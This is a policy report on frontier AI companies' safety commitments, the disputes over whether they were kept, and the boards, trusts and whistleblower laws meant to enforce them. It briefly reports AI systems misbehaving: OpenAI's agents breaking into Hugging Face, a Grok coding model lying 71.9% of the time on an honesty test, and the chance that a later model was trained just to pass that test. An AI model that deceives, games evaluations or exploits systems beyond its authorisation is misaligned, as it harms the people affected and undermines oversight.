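Knowing that a company has a safety framework tells us little about what is in it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are natural in such a young field, but a company could score 54% by combining the best practices its peers already use.

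These scores measure what companies have promised, not what they do, so a company that fully followed a weak framework could score lower than one that ignored a strict framework.

### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

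Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. According to the index, Z.ai and Mistral, which both signed in Seoul, still hadn't published a framework two years later.

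The grades reflect the experts' own standards of good practice, not whether companies kept their promises. DeepSeek, for example, failed even though it never signed the Seoul commitments. The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its fears. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls.

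The institute can't verify companies' official reports about themselves, so it has to assume they are true. For instance, the members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to tell one another about dangerous capabilities and security flaws. In February 2026 the Forum announced that they had done so, but it didn't say which companies had shared what, so outsiders can't judge how well they kept the agreement.

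The experts also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause. If a company did this through a clause about competitors' actions, its own policy is better evidence that rivals influenced it than any grade is.

The Future of Life Institute hopes that public grades will offset competitive pressure by making carelessness embarrassing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in the survey at first, but that more than half now answer it. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one.

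### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

An index reduces a promise to a score, so disputes over what a company promised are easier to follow in individual cases. One of the best known began in July 2023, when OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

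OpenAI disbanded a team of about 25 people less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. Six people familiar with the team's work said that it never received anything close to that share and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous…*.

OpenAI didn't comment to Kahn. That summer it told US senators that it was still keeping the promise, which, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), it described as covering "safety-related research" over several years. It also said that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team.

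The original wording partly supports OpenAI. The announcement said many teams would contribute, and the four years don't end until July 2027. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it at the end.

But OpenAI's promise was about controlling superintelligent AI, and it described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe. If it now counts ordinary product safety toward the 20%, it is counting work it had set apart from the promise.

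The promise also becomes easier to keep as OpenAI grows, because it covers a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI now has ten times as much, the promised amount is only 2% of the total. OpenAI could still meet the literal terms before the deadline, years after the team it had announced ran short of chips. Most of the dispute would be settled if OpenAI published how much computing power it spends on this problem each year.

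### Late documents at Google and xAI

Google had promised governments that it would report publicly on the safety of its models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. At the time, Google was advertising that the model beat competitors by "meaningful margins". It published a six-page card three weeks later.

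Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that more information was "forthcoming". It had also labeled the release a "preview". British lawmakers later called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune (2025). If Google's account is right, it did the safety work on time, but for three weeks people were using the model while nobody outside the company could examine the results. OpenAI had also published its report on a research tool called Deep Research weeks after releasing the tool.

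xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, was later still. It published a draft framework in February 2025, then missed its own deadline of May 10 for the final version, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. A fuller version appeared in August.

xAI's new framework had one unusually clear rule, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side of several disputes. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts by itself, as coding models often do.

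xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit. The rule may have pushed xAI to make the model more honest, or xAI may have trained it to pass the test. A precise rule makes a breach easy to spot, but it also tells the developer exactly what score to aim for.

### Disputes over when a rule applies

OpenAI's framework requires protections against deception and sabotage by any model rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI first gave a model this rating in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The company said that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but was treating it as "high" to be safe.

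The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required protections. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that the protections were only for models that can also work independently for long periods, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's tests suggested that this model couldn't, although the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Which reading is correct may matter in court, because California now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

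The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a more serious dispute. Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model whose risk is "critical" until it has specified good enough safeguards. A model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

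Several safety experts thought the agents' behavior fitted this description, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it was carrying out a review with outside advisers. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but he conceded that OpenAI could dispute this. The definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and the agents may not have exploited the most severe kind.

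Fortune reported in August on a two-week pause in training at OpenAI. The pause might satisfy the framework even if the models were critical, because the framework only requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards before it resumes training.

Google had a similar dispute over its own framework, in which it promises new safety evaluations when an update makes a model materially better. On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations still applied. Google then said it had also done additional evaluations.

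A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Based on the timing and the scores, the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If Google did carry out the extra evaluations before the launch, it kept its promise to evaluate the update, and the complaint is about what it published.

### Whether competition caused these breaches

There is no record in any of these cases of a manager deciding to break a promise because of a rival. The evidence is indirect, and every case has at least one other plausible explanation.

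| Case | What points to competition | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% promise | Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | No agreed way to count the 20%, and the loss of the team's main defender |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card | Google was advertising its lead over competitors | Slow paperwork, or a belief that a "preview" doesn't count |
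| xAI's framework and honesty rule | Only the general pressure to release models | Too few safety staff, or a rule written without coding models in mind |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI was trying to regain its lead in AI coding | A badly drafted rule and no good test of independence |
| OpenAI's "critical" threshold | Only the general pressure to keep developing | A vague definition |
| Deep Think | Only the general pressure to release models | Disagreement over what counts as a new model |

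The dispute over OpenAI's computing power has the most inside testimony, but even there the cause of the shortage isn't clear. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage got worse after November 2023, when its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, a decision that was soon reversed. That timing suggests office politics, but a sixth source said the team had struggled for computing power from the start. Leike's complaint about products is evidence of commercial pressure, though a company without rivals might also prefer to use its chips for something it can sell.

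OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about the research. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to learn by rigorously testing real models. This meant less emphasis on theories about how to make future models safe. If they sincerely thought this was a better way to make AI safe, competition may have played no part in their decision to give the team less than promised.

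Critics usually give too little weight to vague wording when they judge whether a company has kept its promises. The two researchers who scored companies on the White House commitments had no stake in the result, yet they initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers and named ambiguous wording as a main reason. A company that reads its promise differently from its critics may therefore be acting in good faith.

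Still, competition can contribute to all of these other causes. A company in a hurry is more likely to write a loose rule, understaff the team that applies it, and interpret it in a way that allows the model's release. The developers chose such interpretations in the disputes over Grok Code Fast 1, GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think. Gallagher sees companies consistently putting releases ahead of their commitments when the two conflict.

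This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Midas Project searches for violations and nobody files a complaint when a company reads its own rules strictly. OpenAI read its rules strictly when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" without definitive evidence. If it had chosen a lower rating, the rule about extra protections would not have applied. Critics who attack a company after a cautious rating may make it less cautious next time, although ignoring the broken rule would show the company that ratings have no consequences.

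Anthropic's explanation for rewriting its policy is still the clearest evidence that competition erodes promises. But Anthropic made that change openly, and its explanation doesn't show why other companies publish model cards late or withhold a team's chips.

### What a better test would compare

Researchers could learn more by comparing the same company's conduct at different times. The release dates of models and model cards are public, so researchers could check whether a developer takes longer to publish a model's card just after a rival's launch.

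Suppose a developer publishes its model cards an average of two days after release, but 16 days after release if a rival has launched a model in the previous month. Competition might explain the extra 14 days, but so might companies all launching at the same time of year, when the people who write the cards are overworked.

To separate these explanations, the researcher needs a second promise that the same staff must keep but that doesn't delay a release, such as a regular report on misuse. If that report is usually one day late but five days late after a rival's launch, overwork probably accounts for about four of the 14 days, and competition is a plausible explanation for the other ten. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If the cards were just as late whether or not a rival had launched, poor organization would be the better explanation.

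Developers often hear about a competitor's plans and hurry to launch first, so they may break a promise before the rival's release rather than after it. Researchers should therefore examine the weeks before and after each release and give the most weight to launches that surprised the industry, because developers could not have cut corners in anticipation of them.

A similar comparison could show whether making a promise changes how a company behaves. Companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024, so a researcher could check whether each group's conduct improved after signing while the conduct of companies that had not yet signed stayed the same.

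Companies rarely publish how long the tests lasted or who asked to shorten them, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that frontier developers are disclosing less. The dates of documents are easy to collect but are a poor substitute for this information. Evaluators who work inside a company, as Amodei has promised to allow, could record when each test began, when managers wanted it finished and what those managers knew about rivals at the time. Wang and her colleagues suggest that companies also report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway.

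## Whether boards and corporate structures can put safety before profit

Outsiders can usually only guess why a company interpreted its own safety rule loosely or published a report late. The company's directors can ask its managers, and can dismiss the chief executive if they don't believe the answer. How likely they are to do so depends on what the law requires of them and who chose them.

### What the law expects of directors

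In practice, US law gives directors a great deal of room to decide how far to put profit first, though many people believe they must earn shareholders as much money as possible. A version of this belief appears in Mondaq's *From Algorithms To Altruism*, a legal article about xAI. It contrasts benefit corporations with traditional ones, whose directors it describes as having a duty to maximize shareholder value.

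Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Directors there owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. Under the business judgment rule, if they have met both duties in good faith, a court won't consider whether their decision was wise. Most large companies' charters also spare directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

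Courts in other states take a similar view, even of decisions that cost money. In the 1960s, a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the baseball team's president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. Every other major-league team played at night, and the shareholder argued that the Cubs were losing money. Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighborhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case in 1968 because it saw no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest.

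A board that held back an AI model for six months because its engineers were worried would have an easier case than Wrigley, because it could argue that releasing the model might hurt shareholders. A disaster would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and lead to new laws.

The board of an ordinary company can pay for safety measures that it expects to help the company eventually, but it has a weaker legal position if it admits that only people outside the company will ever benefit. This follows from a 2010 case in which a Delaware judge ruled against the founders of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, who wanted to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company can't openly adopt a policy of not trying to increase its value for shareholders.

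Directors also have less freedom when they sell the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said that even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought Twitter was worth. Gadinis may overstate this duty, since Delaware courts have let boards reject a high offer to stay independent. But once directors decide to sell control for cash, they have to seek the best price, even if a lower bidder would run the company more safely.

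### The duty to watch for danger

In a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, a Delaware judge said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Shareholders seldom got far with this rule until 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed over Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people in 2015. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. In 2021, a similar case over two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

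Catastrophic risk is as central to a frontier AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker like Blue Bell, so directors who never discussed it could be in legal trouble. The board committees that companies promised in the White House Accord would at least make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about the risk. But directors who set up a sensible system for monitoring it, consider the system's warnings and then make a bad decision are fairly safe from liability.

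Judges have been more willing to blame directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking a lawful risk that went wrong. In 2009, for example, a Delaware court dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on risky mortgages. Directors' duty to monitor therefore covers more as AI law expands. Now that California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, a director who ignores a breach of the framework may be ignoring illegal conduct.

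Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company, not to people harmed by an AI system.

### What a public benefit corporation adds

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to name a public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit with profit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

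This form would have solved the Craigslist founders' problem, because directors can openly give up profit for the public benefit. But it doesn't require them to put safety first. They meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A shareholder would struggle to win a case against Anthropic's board for turning down a lucrative contract for humanity's sake, and would struggle just as much to win one for accepting the contract with too little caution.

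Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic expected before listing, 2% would be $28 billion, so the listing made it far easier for its shareholders to qualify. But people seldom buy shares in order to sue for lower profits. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they must weigh. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the damage OpenAI's agents did, but not for weighing Hugging Face's interests badly.

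The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the public benefit, but Delaware doesn't require an independent check of the report. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test would come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. She also worried that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" might not know how to measure that benefit.

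A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. In Delaware this takes a majority vote of the shareholders, unless the charter requires a larger one. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported more than a year later. In the meantime, Mondaq was still warning xAI's investors about the risks of owning a benefit corporation.

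### OpenAI's nonprofit and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's first structure went much further than a public benefit corporation. When it needed outside money in 2019, the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission instead of to investors. Most directors could not hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on certain decisions.

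OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their money, so one who put in $10 million could get at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The cap did little to reduce the pressure for revenue before investors reached it, because an investor who has only doubled their money wants growth as much as one whose returns have no cap.

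On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. They had a clear legal right to do so. Five days later Altman was back, and only one of the four was still a director.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, campaigned for Altman's return along with venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them owned shares they would soon be able to sell at a company valuation of around $86 billion. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they might have kept control of the nonprofit but lost nearly all its staff.

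The directors also gave little explanation for dismissing Altman. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Employees had heard none of this when they had to choose a side. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter demanding its reversal.

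The case is imperfect evidence that financial pressure will always defeat a safety-minded board. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or advance warning to key stakeholders. A board with a documented safety problem, a successor whom the staff respected and another supplier of computing power might have been able to uphold its decision. But part-time directors would find it hard to arrange these things in secret, and they need most of them in place before they announce a decision.

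### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control, saying it needed to do so to raise more money. Former employees and other critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Attorneys general can protect a charity's assets on behalf of the public, and the business was one of the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025. When it completed the restructuring in October, it removed the profit cap, but the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company's board.

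Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the deal on certain conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can require safeguards and can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
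- The committee's chair, who at the time was the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but can observe its meetings and see its information.
- OpenAI has to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than both public benefit law and the duty Anthropic has described to its investors, because it requires directors to ignore profit on safety questions instead of weighing it against safety. It is also easier to enforce, since the attorneys general don't need to own shares or prove a financial loss. But directors can still argue about whether a decision is mainly about safety. If they cut a month of testing because they think it unnecessary, they can call that a safety judgment even if they were also thinking about a rival's launch.

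Another weakness is that the Foundation's directors largely supervise themselves. In April 2026, all but one of them also sat on the company's board. The Foundation also funds its charitable work from its stake in the company, so it loses money when the company holds back a product. That stake has fallen to about 22.5%, which was worth roughly $190 billion at the March 2026 valuation.

OpenAI's directors once had another power over Microsoft, the company's biggest investor. Under the contract between the two companies, the directors could declare that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, which would have cut Microsoft off from later technology. The 2025 deal required an independent panel of experts to confirm any such declaration. The two companies dropped the clause in April 2026.

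That same month, Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, asked a court to reverse the restructuring. His attempt ended in May, when a jury found that he had missed a three-year deadline to sue. The finding did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The Foundation's control now depends mainly on how closely two elected officials, who each have a large office to run, continue to monitor it.

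### Anthropic's trust

Before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and thought about how a structure like OpenAI's might fail. They began with a public benefit corporation and added a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust holds special Class T shares that let it elect a growing number of directors. The shares pay no dividends, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees should have no financial interest in the company.

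The trust can't dismiss the chief executive. A company spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023 that it could not remove any employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus either. The trust has to act through the board, which has seven seats after the listing:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
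| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust, but only if the board's nominating committee consents |

The founders are expected to control the nominating committee, according to Boston 25 News, and the trust also needs the committee's consent to remove the seventh director. Suppose the board votes on whether to release a new model that the trustees think is too dangerous. If the trust's three directors vote against release and the three elected by the founders vote for it, the seventh director decides. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees can't replace that director without the founders' consent. They can freely replace their own three directors, but those three already oppose the release.

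Even the trust's own three directors owe their duties to the company, so they don't have to do what the trustees want. The trustees can only persuade or replace them.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told The Irish Times that these changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed (*After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). The trust's majority was already fragile before the listing. The earlier charter let it fill four of the seven board seats outright, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), but one of its directors resigned in May 2026 and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust therefore had no actual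 majority for at least four months, though it could have restored one by filling the seat.

### How others can override the trust

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It didn't publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large that majority had to be or who held the votes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that the trust served to protect managers from shareholders' claims and did little to restrain the managers themselves. In 2026, loops found no shareholder override in the company's charter and concluded that any such provision had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. A second unpublished contract may limit which directors the trust can choose.

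The prospectus moved the power to overrule the trust toward insiders. thezvi reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to do so. Outside investors can't do so by themselves, which reduces the danger Anthropic's original critics feared most, a revolt by Google, Amazon or impatient fund managers. But if the founders wanted to take a risk that the trustees opposed, they and the staff who work for them would have the power to override the trust.

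The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, held by a company the seven of them own. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1%. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. A deadlock among the founders would therefore give the decision to the public shareholders.

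The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile shareholder could not replace all the shareholders' directors at a single meeting. At present the trust matters more as a successor to the founders than as a check on them. Its Class T share has no expiry date, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have gone.

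Anthropic's founders have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, which would have been worth some $20 billion at the valuation Anthropic expected before the listing. They have pledged to give away 80%. Each would still have about $4 billion, so the pledge reduces their financial interest in a release but doesn't remove it.

The trustees have no such interest, but they may lack the expertise to challenge a technical decision. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body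 but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's safety framework now lets the trust commission outside reviews to help it. The company must also tell the trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

During the crisis at OpenAI, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at his company. Time reported that he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. If Israel is right, investors need not worry that Anthropic's chief executive will be suddenly dismissed, but the trustees also can't reliably remove a chief executive they have lost confidence in, even in an emergency.

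### Companies that a founder or parent controls

Meta and SpaceX have no body like the trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Their boards could formally dismiss Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk as chief executive, but each man has enough votes to replace most directors who tried. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, reports to Alphabet's chief executive. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of the company's votes.

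When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board, and they later spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks without granting it. Google had put its motto, "Don't be evil," in its 2004 prospectus, but Boston 25 News pointed out that those words were never legally binding.

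A founder with a majority of the votes can act against investors' wishes. Zuckerberg could cancel a profitable model, and shareholders could do little except sell. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic defends its founders' votes on these grounds and told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. The argument works if the founder cares more about safety than the investors do, but founder control gives no protection if the founder wants to move faster than they do, changes their mind, or leaves control to somebody else.

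Investors are sometimes more cautious than the people running a company. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. Those shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg, so their warnings had little effect until the company faced a large payment.

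Investors have not deterred founder control either. According to figures Lichtenberg took from the economist Jay Ritter, about 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, wrote to SpaceX to object to Musk's control. Its director, Glenn Davis, told The Irish Times that Anthropic's founders are also accountable to themselves. But when investment managers called Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, before the listing, few asked about the company's governance.

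Set side by side, the structures differ most in who can remove the person who makes the decision:

| Developer | Who can stop a release | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the company's board, or the Foundation's safety committee | The company's board can dismiss the chief executive; the Foundation's board can replace the company's directors and chooses the committee |
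| Anthropic | The chief executive or the board | The board can dismiss the chief executive; the trust can replace three directors alone and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
| Google DeepMind | Its head, or Alphabet's chief executive or board | Alphabet's managers and board, and ultimately Page and Brin |
| Meta | Zuckerberg or the board | The board can dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he can then replace the board |
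| SpaceX | Musk or the board | As at Meta, with Musk in Zuckerberg's place |

On paper, OpenAI has the strongest check on releases, because its safety committee can halt one without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's trustees are better protected from financial pressure but have less direct control over release decisions.

At all five companies, managers know far more than the people who oversee them. A board committee that meets every few weeks sees a summary of the tests, and the managers who want to release the model often decide what that summary includes. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies may not sell a product until outsiders have examined the trial data. Gadinis told Boston 25 News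 that a stock market listing may do as much for openness as any of Anthropic's special arrangements, because investors will keep asking questions. But investors will mostly ask about what affects the share price, and a weak test of whether a model deceives its makers may not seem to affect it.

### Employees who speak up or leave

The people who run a test are the most likely to notice that it is weak. Until 2024, OpenAI discouraged them from talking about it after they left by asking departing staff to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise and let them keep their shares.

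The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked them not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

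The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. In 2024 it was legal to release a powerful model after a week of careless testing, so an employee who revealed such a release might have had no protection.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 closed part of this gap. A large developer may not punish staff who report that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The company must offer an anonymous channel, tell the person who made the report each month what it is doing about it, and pass reports to its directors every quarter. This gives directors a source of information that managers don't fully control. But the protection covers only employees whose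 job is to assess or manage such risks. Contractors and engineers on other teams who find a problem have to rely on older laws.

A stock market listing also gives federal protection to employees who report that the company has misled its investors. A researcher who believes that Anthropic or SpaceX has described its safeguards falsely in a filing is therefore better protected in reporting it than one who believes that the safeguards are accurately described but inadequate.

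Employees who don't expect to change anything from inside can leave. About half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers did so in 2024. Jan Leike resigned that May and joined Anthropic the same month. Competition makes leaving in protest easier, since a rival is usually hiring, and a developer is hurt by losing such people to a competitor. But their departure also leaves the company with fewer people who would object to the next release. If the most cautious tenth of the staff resign every year, their warnings may attract attention, but managers will face less opposition to each new decision.

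Shares give employees an incentive in the other direction. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of staff who had been there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The offer valued the company at $61.5 billion. Anthropic expected to list at more than 20 times that value, although each old share has gained less because the company has issued new shares since. Employees who can sell part of their holdings can better afford to resign, so a buyback makes it easier for them to dissent. The value of their remaining shares still depends on the company growing and avoiding a disaster.

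More than 700 OpenAI employees signed the letter that helped bring Altman back within days. Eleven people from the same company signed the letter about the right to warn, and 19 months passed before a state law first gave some of their colleagues part of what they had asked for. Signing the first letter protected the value of everyone's shares and carried little risk once most colleagues had signed. Those who signed the second were exposed and could expect no money from it. Employees could probably stop almost any release if most of them refused to work on it, but so far they have used that kind of power only to save their company and restore its chief executive.

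## Agreements between competitors to slow down or set standards

If one developer's staff refused to work on a dangerous model, its rivals could still build one. An agreement between developers could restrain all of them. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed some form of agreement in 2026, but the accord their companies signed at the White House that September does not limit how fast they develop AI.

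### What an agreement has to do

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented companies from the earlier examples, agree to train new models more slowly. They need a limit that both measure in the same way, such as a maximum amount of computing power per training run. If they only promised to be careful, each would decide for itself whether it had kept the promise.

Each also needs a way to find out whether the other is cheating, and a response that makes cheating unprofitable. Suppose Birch can earn an extra $500 million a month by secretly training faster. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed $3 billion if Alder would take six months to find out, but only $500 million if it would take one month. If Alder has only an even chance of finding out, the penalty has to be twice as large. It could be a fine or a ban on selling the model. Alder could also return to full speed, and Birch would lose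 whatever the agreement was worth to it.

The agreement also has to include every developer close enough to catch up soon. If a third company, Cedar, stays outside and is two months behind, it will soon overtake Alder and Birch, but they can ignore it for a while if it is three years behind.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

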